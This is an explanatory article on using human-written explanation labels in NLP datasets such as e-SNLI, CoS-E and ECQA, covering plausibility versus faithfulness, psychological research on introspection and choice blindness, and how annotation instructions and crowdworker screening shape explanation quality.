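# Can models learn to explain from human justifications? The problem of labelling explanations in natural language processing

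## What is an explanation label, and what is it for?

An explanation label is a reason a person gives for the correct answer to an example in a dataset. Researchers use these labels to train or grade language-processing models. The idea extends supervised learning, the standard way to build systems that classify text. In supervised learning, researchers gather inputs, such as film reviews, and people label each one with the answer the system should produce, such as "positive" or "negative". The answer the researchers treat as correct is called the gold label. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the gold labels as closely as possible, and the researchers test the model on examples they held back. The algorithm receives no information about why a review counts as positive.

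Annotators, the people who label data, already indicate what the right answers are. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that they also indicate why, "at least by coarse hints".

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to explain the gold labels of SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. One premise describes a laughing child in a yellow plastic swing, with a dark-haired woman standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The gold label is neutral, because the two may well be mother and daughter but the premise does not establish it. An annotator explained: "Child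 does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) is the main review of datasets of human explanations. It treats each explanation as an answer to the question of why an input has its label, and it distinguishes three formats.

A highlight, which many papers call an extractive rationale, marks words, phrases or sentences of the input. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) represents it as a list of importance scores, one for each element of the input. In practice the scores are often just ones and zeros. For the swing pair, an annotator might mark "mother" and "daughter" in the hypothesis. A highlight should be short. It should also be sufficient, meaning that a reader can recover the label from the marked words alone. Some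 researchers also want it to be comprehensive, so that the unmarked remainder no longer supports the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will waste no more words on it. Marking only the insult is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the refusal to say more still shows that the review is negative.

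The swing highlight is not sufficient, because a reader who sees only "mother" and "daughter" cannot tell that the premise supports neither word. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that highlights cannot justify the neutral pairs in e-SNLI and that only the written reasons can. They find the same problem in a dataset of online comments labelled for personal attacks, where a harmless comment contains no attack and so there is nothing to highlight.

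Free-text explanations, written in the annotator's own words, do not have this limit. The sentence about the swing relates a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis, which marks alone cannot do. Free text can also bring in facts from outside the input. In another e-SNLI pair, a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around a yard in the hypothesis, and the annotator wrote that "a race track is not usually in someone's yard". Neither sentence states this fact. This freedom makes quality harder to control, and the papers that introduced e-SNLI and CoS-E, a set of explained answers to commonsense questions, both stress the difficulty.

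Structured explanations sit between the two. Annotators use ordinary language but follow a set form, such as a chain of facts that leads from a science question to its answer. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) uses a form designed for NLI. Annotators link a phrase in the premise to a phrase in the hypothesis and name the relation between them: same meaning, opposite meaning, or one broader than the other. In the swing pair, an annotator would link "child" to the narrower "daughter" and "woman" to the narrower "mother". A broader term in the premise suggests the neutral label. If the premise mentioned a mother and the hypothesis a woman, the relation would support entailment. These rules let the researchers check the form of each annotation and return those that lacked a required link. They also restrict what annotators can express.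 Someone could link "track" and "yard" as opposites, but could not add that people rarely have a race track at home.

### What researchers do with the reasons

Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three uses. One is to give a model extra help in learning the task itself. The two sentences of the swing pair contain 33 words, and an algorithm that receives only the label "neutral" has no indication which of them matter, so it may give weight to irrelevant details such as the colour of the woman's trousers. Zaidan and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, in which many features of an input could be responsible for its label and it usually takes a lot of data to find out which ones are. Marking "mother" and "daughter" leaves the algorithm with fewer features to consider.

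Researchers also train a model to produce the annotator's reason as well as the label, so that it gives a justification with each answer. Finally, they use human reasons to grade machine explanations, scoring each one by how closely it matches the annotator's.

A reason that suits one of these uses can suit another poorly. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they didn't have to mark everything and could skim a plot summary. This is reasonable, and saves time, if the marks are hints for a learning algorithm. But using the same marks as an answer key would penalise a model for picking out a good passage that the annotator had skimmed past. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that a later team judged these highlights not comprehensive and collected new annotations for 200 reviews.

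### From film reviews to 65 datasets

The oldest work in Hartmann and Sonntag's survey dates from 2004, but the dataset of Zaidan and colleagues is the usual point of reference. They took an existing collection of 2,000 film reviews, and one of the team bolded the passages that supported the classification in 1,800 of them, on average between eight and nine per review. They wanted to get more from each annotated review because labelled data is expensive, and a person who has read a review closely enough to classify it has already found some reasons. In a smaller timing study, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long to mark both the reasons and the class as to mark the class alone. The fourth took more than four times as long.

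In 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović listed 65 datasets, most from the preceding one or two years. Of these entries, 24 contain highlights, 27 free text and 14 structured explanations, with e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E appearing under both highlights and free text. The datasets range from a handful of examples to about 569,000 in e-SNLI, and all but one are in English. Some entries did not begin as explanations. One reading-comprehension dataset has sentence highlights because its creators wanted to check that each question required several sentences to answer. The reasons in a fact-checking dataset are the concluding paragraphs of published fact-checks, which a program copied from the web.

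*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that human explanations are still slow and costly to collect. Researchers now often have large language models write explanations instead. They also study chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists as a third common form of explanation alongside highlights and free text.

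### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can be called good because it is plausible or because it is faithful, and much of the dispute over explanation labels concerns the difference. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's answer.

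An explanation can convince people and still be completely false of the model that gives it. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that received SNLI's hypotheses without their premises and still chose the right label 67% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. It could do so because certain words tend to occur with certain labels. For instance, "friends" and "old" are frequent in neutral hypotheses. Suppose that a model labels the swing pair neutral because of such an association, and then outputs the annotator's sentence about mothers and daughters. People would find the explanation convincing, but it would not describe how the model chose the label.

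Researchers test plausibility and faithfulness in different ways. They often measure plausibility by how much a highlight overlaps with human highlights. They test a highlight's faithfulness without using human explanations, by deleting the highlighted words to see whether the model's answer changes, or by keeping only those words to see whether it stays the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was true of it, they would not need the explanation. They add that, for similar reasons, nobody can supply training labels for faithfulness. If a model wrongly labels the swing pair as entailment, for example, a human justification of "neutral" cannot describe how it got there. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility dominates in a text generator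 trained on human explanations, with no guarantee of faithfulness. Their argument leaves open whether training on human reasons could change how a model arrives at its answers, so that the reasons became true of it.

An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Sun calls this helpfulness utility and keeps it separate from the other two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would show nothing about how the system decides. In a courtroom, mistaking a useful explanation for a faithful one could do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and mistakes a plausible but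 unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

### Why a vote cannot settle a reason

The gold labels of SNLI combine several people's opinions into one answer. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected five labels for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs and adopted any label that at least three of the five people had chosen. At least three people agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. The procedure works because each person picks exactly one of three options, so identical votes can be counted.

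Written reasons cannot be combined in this way. One annotator of the swing pair pointed to the family relation. Another could object that the woman is standing behind the child and may not be playing with her, and a third that nothing in the premise shows the woman is young. Each reason is correct and supports the label "neutral", yet they have almost nothing in common. Choosing one by vote would discard valid answers. Voting on highlights word by word would also fail, because if these people each marked a single word, "daughter", "playing" and "young", no word would have a majority and the combined highlight would be empty. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore warn against assuming that an example has one correct explanation, since a grader with a single reference would mark down a model for giving another valid one.

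The usual statistics reflect the same difference. For class labels, researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) describe two annotators who sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. Given how often each annotator uses each category, they would agree on 54 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.35. SNLI scores 0.70 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and 0.60 for the neutral class, the lowest of the three. Artstein and Poesio point out that high agreement does not make a label right, because two observers may share a prejudice.

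Kappa needs a fixed list of categories, which free text lacks. For free text, researchers often use BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts. A low score may mean that people had different reasons, or only that they worded the same reason differently. When Camburu and colleagues compared one human explanation of each test pair with two others, the score was 22.51. Explanations from one of their models scored 22.40 against the same references. They took the similar scores as evidence against BLEU and graded explanations by hand instead.

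A justification can work as a label only if people are able to supply it, and Hartmann and Sonntag relay the warning that someone who can choose the right label may still lack the deeper knowledge needed to explain it. Justifications must also be consistent enough for a model to find a pattern in them, even where several are correct. They must be informative, unlike a sentence that merely repeats the premise and denies that it implies the hypothesis, which would fit any neutral pair. Finally, they must describe the right thing, which is the relation between the sentences if the model is learning to classify sentence pairs, or the model's internal process if it is supposed to report its own reasons. Annotators can work out the relation by reading the sentences, but they have never observed the model's internal process.

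## Can people say why they chose a label?

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) argues that researchers who collect explanation labels should not assume, as they usually do, that someone who can choose the right label can also give a valid reason for it. Psychologists have found that people can often predict something without being able to explain it, that their reports of their own mental processes can be wrong, and that everyday explanations are always incomplete. How far these findings undermine a dataset depends on what its annotators had to explain, and NLP researchers use "explanation" for several different things.

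### Mechanisms, evidence and procedures

Tan adapts a classification by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo to sort the explanations in language datasets by the information they convey. In a fact-checking example, one sentence describes *No Way Out* as the debut album of the rapper Puff Daddy, and the next begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The claim to check is that the album came out in 1997, and the gold label is that the text supports it. An annotator who selects the two sentences has supplied evidence. An annotator who writes that "it" refers to the album and that the date is its release date has supplied a proximal mechanism, an account of how to infer the label from the text. The account is partial because it does not define a year or point out that 1997 is one.

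A procedure is a rule that someone can apply directly. In one task, a system decides whether two people are married. One input mentions "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the explanation is that the words "and his wife" appear between the two names. A programmer could turn this into a rule and run it on other sentences, but a person could follow the rule without knowing what a wife is. Tan cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who separates explanation from this sort of know-how. People can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works.

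Highlights are evidence in this sense. The two selected sentences show a reader where to look, but the reader still has to work out that "it" is the album. An annotator who misunderstood the inference could select the same sentences as one who understood it. Tan therefore holds that evidence alone does not explain anything, and would prefer researchers to call it evidence or a rationale. Such evidence may still be useful for training or grading a model.

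Mechanisms are closer to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation, but they are harder to collect. Tan gives two examples from e-SNLI, both with the right label. In one, the premise describes men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The annotator's explanation, "The men are attending the festival", only repeats the hypothesis. In the other, the premise describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. That is an inference, but it has nothing to do with the hypothesis, which follows because the premise already contains it.

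### Knowing an answer without being able to explain it

Tan draws the distinction between labelling and explaining from a 1998 paper by Wilson and Keil, which ranks prediction, understanding, explanation and theories in order of increasing depth. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Someone who could explain it would probably also be able to predict what would happen if a particular part of the engine failed. Ordinary labelling requires only the prediction. Similarly, people know from common sense that they shouldn't slap a stranger, but it is unclear whether they could explain why in any detail.

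People also tend to overestimate how much they can explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. They taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, they reported less understanding than before. Participants overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

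Part of the overestimate may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how it uses radio waves. People who rate their understanding of a device may similarly be thinking of how to use it. The comparison with annotation is also imperfect, because most people have never examined a zipper's mechanism, whereas someone annotating a sentence pair can see both sentences.

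Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman, whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found that people who had to explain in detail how a political policy works became less confident that they understood it and more moderate in their attitudes. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had neither effect. If annotators respond in the same way, asking them for reasons will not alert them to a gap in their understanding, and they may confidently submit a reason that doesn't connect the text to the label.

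### Reports on one's own reasoning

An annotator who has to say why they just called a review positive may try to recall what led to that judgement. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the best-known evidence that people do this badly. In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

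In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, students who had learned the relevant pair gave the expected answer 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. Nearly all of them could still remember the word pair, but almost none gave it as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the causes people named may often have mattered more than the cue. The students' explanations may well have been true, but they left out the word pair's influence.

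People also reported influences that had no effect. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, rather than by observing their own thinking. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving participants a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether she was physically attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group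 of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
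| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants described the influences on their intelligence ratings almost perfectly. The observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98, so the participants' accuracy is not evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson attribute it to a shared idea of what should count as a sign of intelligence. For the other three judgements, the participants' reports had little or no positive relation to what had influenced their ratings, but still resembled the observers' guesses.

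The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies to people as well as models. An annotator who labels a review positive may write what generally makes reviews positive, which may differ from their own reason for choosing the label.

Most of these experiments compared groups, so they could seldom prove that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in at most 26% when later reports were included. Raters who did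 not know which trials involved a swap found the reasons for swapped and genuine choices equally detailed, emotional and confident.

Some of the reasons must have been invented, because they referred to features that only the rejected face had. Other people praised a smile while looking at a solemn face, so they must have been describing their original choice. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect, which they call choice blindness, with jam and tea. After participants had chosen, the experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked participants to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit.

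The choice blindness experiments show that people can fluently justify an answer they did not give. The experiments concern matters of taste, though, and a swapped label on a sentence pair might be much easier to notice. The annotators of e-SNLI routinely had to explain gold labels that other people had chosen. An annotator's ability to write a reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. Tan notes that people also produce explanations for incorrect labels, and for tasks they perform poorly.

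People may also give an acceptable reason for a choice that was influenced by an unacceptable one. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), participants making hypothetical college admissions decisions favoured Black candidates over White ones but justified their choices with information unrelated to race. Their levels of prejudice predicted both their choices and their justifications. A second study found that the justifications arose while people were evaluating the candidates, not only afterwards. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on race and gender in which participants arbitrarily inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

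These findings complicate a prediction by Nisbett and Wilson, who expected university admissions officials to describe their own criteria reasonably accurately because formal rules set them out. But people can also learn from rules which reasons are acceptable to give. For example, an annotator who is harsher on comments from one group of speakers could still justify each "offensive" label by highlighting a rude word. Each highlight would be correct, but together the highlights would not show that the annotator had treated the same word as harmless in other people's comments.

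### What people can report

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), the main defence of verbal reports, argues that their accuracy depends on what experimenters ask and when. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. People who think aloud while solving a problem only have to put that information into words, but those who answer later may have to retrieve it from long-term memory and may fill the gaps by inference. If they never attended to the information, they can only infer it.

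Ericsson and Simon argue that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, experimenters asked for information of this last sort. In one, the experimenter told a participant that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. The participant had no memory of the average person and could only speculate. In other studies, experimenters asked people how they would have behaved under different conditions, or left enough time for the relevant memories to fade. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose many of their test situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, but add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They accept that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them mid-judgement or coached them in introspection.

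When people follow a rule they have consciously formulated, their reports closely match their behaviour. In an early card-sorting study, Verplanck and Oskamp claimed that the rules people stated did not match what they did, because people rewarded for correct placements put cards in the right pile more often than they stated a correct rule. But there were only two piles, so someone who did not know the rule would still be right half the time. After correcting for lucky guesses, Ericsson and Simon estimate that people knew the answer on 43.6% of trials, close to the 48.4% on which they stated a correct or closely related rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In a similar study by Schwartz, people's reasons matched their placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

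Card sorting is a favourable case, however. Ericsson and Simon say that acts of immediate recognition, and processes that practice has made automatic, leave few intermediate steps in short-term memory. Much of reading is like this, so an annotator who sees at once that a review is hostile may have nothing to report except that conclusion. Ericsson and Simon also warn that people asked for their motives and reasons may not have that information at all. Their defence therefore applies much better to an annotator who talks through a difficult example than to one who labels hundreds of reviews and types a reason after each.

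The original articles in this debate are closer together than *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* suggests by treating the debate as typical of the polarised positions that psychologists take on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that these are what people can report according to their model. They still disagree about whether people are aware of the processes that produce those results.

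### Reasons that anyone can check

Introspection matters much less if an explanation label need not describe anyone's thinking. The annotator's reason for the swing pair, that a child need not be a daughter or a woman a mother, supports the label with a claim about words. Any competent reader can check that claim against the two sentences, and it would be just as good if the annotator had guessed the label first. Tan also distinguishes reports of subjective mental processes from tasks such as judging entailment, where annotators follow guidelines that people can agree on.

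A justification is correct if it supports the label, whereas an introspective report is correct only if it describes what led the person to choose the label. The experiments on stockings and faces show that introspective reports can be wrong, but they do not show that people cannot construct a sound argument. Most of the psychological evidence therefore does not undermine NLI explanations, provided that researchers treat them as arguments rather than records of human reasoning. The explanations can still be bad arguments, like the one about the bike competition.

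People's explanations will also be incomplete. Tan, citing Keil and Lombrozo, notes that people do not start from axioms and set out every deductive step. The annotator of the swing pair did not mention that a mother and daughter would also fit the premise, which is the step that rules out contradiction. When an inference is obvious, there may be almost nothing to say, which may be why the annotator of the festival pair just repeated the hypothesis.

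An explanation shouldn't be rejected outright because it is incomplete. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete too, because a complete one would require knowing every variable in a causal system. Human readers can often supply the missing steps from what they already know. A model that lacks this knowledge may not be able to, so what annotators leave out matters more when training a model than in conversation between people. Tan thinks incomplete explanations can still be very useful, and recommends studying which parts of a mechanism people tend to mention.

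Other tasks combine public evidence with private judgement. A film review may contain both praise and criticism, and Tan notes that its label often depends on one outweighing the other. Annotators can point to the phrases, and anyone can confirm that they are favourable or unfavourable, but it is harder to say how much each phrase counted. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how heavily they relied on different factors, such as a company's growth potential. Researchers then calculated the weights statistically from the professionals' judgements. The stated and calculated weights differed seriously in every study that allowed the comparison, although almost all found some correspondence. That correspondence may only mean that the professionals remembered the rules from their training. If a highlight's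 importance scores are meant to show what swayed the annotator, they would need evidence of this kind to support them.

### Labels that people decide and labels that the world decides

A public argument also needs an agreed standard for what counts as the right answer. Tan distinguishes emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, researchers want a model to reproduce human judgement, so people decide the gold labels. NLI and most question answering are emulation tasks. In a discovery task, the label comes from a social or biological process outside the annotator's control, such as how popular a tweet became or whether a medical treatment worked. Detecting fake hotel reviews is also a discovery task, because whether the writer stayed at the hotel doesn't depend on what annotators think.

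Neither defence of human explanations helps much with discovery tasks. Suppose an annotator predicts that a post will be popular because it is funny. From accurate introspection, we would learn why the annotator made the prediction, but not why the post spread. The reason also cannot serve as a public argument, as an NLI explanation can, because no shared rule connects being funny with being popular. Researchers would have to test it against outcomes, for example by checking whether funny posts spread further than comparable posts.

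Telling annotators the outcome beforehand would not solve this. They could then always explain the right label, but people in the choice-blindness experiments gave equally confident reasons for choices they had made and choices they had not. An annotator who learns that a post was popular may call it refreshingly blunt, while another who learns that it failed may call it rude. In discovery tasks, models can find patterns that people do not recognise, so training a model to match human reasons could draw it away from the patterns that predict the outcome.

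Emulation tasks do not guarantee good explanations either. In the experiments with faces, each participant was the only authority on which face they preferred, but their reasons were still unreliable. Tan also mentions a dataset in which people explained their moves in a game. The players chose their own moves, but the rules of the game determine whether a move was good, and players often choose poor ones. A sincere explanation of a poor move would be attached to a label that a model should not copy.

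For some tasks, the wording of the question determines whether an annotator can demonstrate the answer from the text. An annotator can show whether two given sentences support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. But if the question is whether the album actually came out that year, the same explanation would be wrong if the sentences contained a mistake.

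## How are human explanations collected, and what do the instructions change?

Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label, and had to explain why the label was right. The researchers wanted explanations that made sense without the sentence pair, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

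Free text is difficult to check automatically, so workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. For entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. According to Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the neutral rule exists because workers often looked for details in the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when they should have done the reverse. In the swing pair, for example, the hypothesis omits the colour of the swing, but this doesn't affect the label.

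A program in the worker's browser rejected explanations that had fewer than three words, copied either sentence, or contained nothing but highlighted words. The researchers added the last check because a reason has to connect the important words. If the annotator of the swing pair highlighted "mother" and "daughter", both "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" and "Mother does not imply daughter" would pass every check, though the second does not explain the label.

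Some workers passed the checks by using a template that would fit any neutral pair, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers listed 56 such templates and searched the dataset for explanations that differed from one of them by fewer than ten characters. The matches made up 11% of the dataset, and the researchers collected new explanations to replace them.

Even then, e-SNLI explanations largely followed 28 other patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that researchers should treat every template as a fault. Using this pattern still requires picking out the two phrases that matter, whereas the rejected formulas require only copying. Camburu and colleagues later called the remaining patterns a natural consequence of the task and the dataset. The collection rules may also have encouraged them, because "X implies Y" is an easy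 way to reuse highlighted words and link them with new ones.

Camburu graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an overall error rate of 9.62%, with rates of 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailment. These figures are hard to reconcile, since SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, which would put the overall rate near 12%. Entailment was still clearly the hardest, partly because of how explanations were graded. One mismatch is enough to make a pair neutral or contradictory, so one correct argument earned full marks. An entailment explanation had to justify everything in the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain, so a worker who gave one of three required arguments scored only a third. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often stopped after one argument.

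In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis nearly repeats part of the premise, and workers just paraphrased it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* says this was not strictly an error, because these pairs contained nothing salient to explain. Camburu still marked the paraphrases down, reasoning that workers could have phrased the point as an argument.

### Two sets of reasons for the same questions

CoS-E and a later dataset, ECQA, both explain the answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E on Mechanical Turk with fewer controls than e-SNLI used. They showed each worker a question, the options and the correct answer, and asked: "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers had to highlight at least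 one word of the question and write at least four words that were not simply a piece of the question or the options. Only one worker explained each question. The researchers replaced template answers, such as a statement that the chosen option was the only correct one.

Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations remained noisy, but found them good enough to train their model. In the larger version of CoS-E, which covers 10,962 questions, the explanation for 529 of them is "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys". Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single annotator was responsible. The sentence met the four-word minimum. Another 522 explanations are variants of "this word is the most relevant", and 134 consist of "health complications", which is too short to have passed the check that Rajani and colleagues describe. Together these three make up about 11% of the dataset. A program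 that checks each submission separately cannot detect a sentence pasted hundreds of times, but counting duplicates would have caught it.

There were problems besides duplicates. Before collecting a separate set of commonsense explanations for *COPA-SSE* (2022), one of the researchers read a random sample of 1,200 CoS-E explanations and judged only a small fraction relevant and thorough enough to be acceptable.

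In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) defined a good explanation before collecting any. It should include every fact needed to justify the answer, rule out each wrong option, leave out anything redundant and read as a coherent paragraph. They hired a private annotation firm instead of using an open platform. For each question, an annotator wrote simple facts in favour of the right answer, facts against the wrong ones, and then a paragraph that combined them. A separate team at the firm checked the work, and the researchers also made random checks.

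One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be: outside, in a park, on a roof, in a tree or in the air. The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA annotator wrote that a frisbee is a plastic disc designed to skim through the air, that it can be outside or in a park at any time, and could be on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA paragraphs average about 50 words, compared with 7 for CoS-E explanations.

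Three judges compared the two datasets' explanations for 100 questions. On average, they preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases and CoS-E in 0.3%. The comparison favoured ECQA to some extent, because one of the criteria was whether an explanation refuted the wrong options, which Rajani and colleagues had not asked their workers to do. When judges rated ECQA alone, they gave full marks to 83% of the sampled sets of supporting facts but only 67% of the sets of opposing facts, which refute the wrong options.

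Some options may be impossible to refute. The annotators marked 32 questions as ambiguous, and *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) points out that CommonsenseQA contains questions with several correct or very similar options. One question is what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The gold answer is "meow", but cats also sleep and shed fur. The CoS-E worker wrote "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", which is true but irrelevant. The ECQA annotator wrote that a cat communicates by meowing, not by sleeping all day or shedding fur. This works only if the question is about communication, which isn't stated. Requiring annotators to reject every alternative may therefore make their explanations more thorough but also make the gold label look more certain than it is.

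### How the question shapes the answer

Researchers who want to know why an input has its label seldom ask annotators that question directly. Tan considers it too open-ended to produce useful explanations, and calls the narrower questions researchers ask instead "proxy questions". For film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. In 2020, Sen and colleagues asked for all the words that reflect the review's sentiment.

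A review might call a film "one of the best films of the year" and "a psychological masterpiece". An annotator looking for the most important words could mark only "masterpiece", but one looking for all the important words would also have to mark "best". A model that highlighted both would match the second annotator better. The questions also differ in what counts as a reason. A three-hour running time might be a reason not to see a film without reflecting any sentiment. In both cases the annotators mark only words that support the label, so the highlights of a mixed review omit the reviewer's points on the other side.

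Annotators for the fact-checking dataset FEVER had to consider whether the sentences they selected would, on their own, give them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. This makes sufficiency part of the task. But as Tan notes, people probably differ over how strong a reason has to be.

Instructions that work for one task may confuse annotators on another. Annotators can easily find evidence of sentiment in a review by looking for positive or negative words. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) reports that researchers cannot ask for evidence of a commonsense answer as simply. For example, people can tell that a frisbee in play is in the air because they know what people do with frisbees, but no word in the question states this. The researchers therefore told their annotators that other crowdworkers had written the questions so that people could answer them from common sense,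 without further context.

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) found that the task and the interface design greatly affected which kinds of highlights people chose, and that participants varied widely.

### A controlled test of workers and instructions

Comparing published datasets cannot show how much the instructions matter, because the texts and the workers differ too. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, held the texts constant. They chose 100 CoS-E questions and 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts, keeping only items with a correct and unambiguous gold label. For each item, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the gold label and marked each word as important or not. In the instructions, the researchers warned that they would reject any submission with no words marked.

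The first experiment varied which workers could take part. Mechanical Turk records what share of a worker's past submissions employers have approved, and many researchers use this approval rate to screen workers. About 17% of the CoS-E submissions from workers with a rate above 80% had no words marked, compared with about 1.7% from workers above 95%. But at every approval level, some workers marked only the first word of the text, or marked words apparently at random, including punctuation. Even some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification consistently submitted poor annotations.

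Time was not a reliable guide either. Chiang and Lee expected an item to take about 40 seconds. On the film reviews, the workers with the lowest approval threshold took the longest on average, at 71 seconds, but about a third took less than 30 seconds and another third took more than 90.

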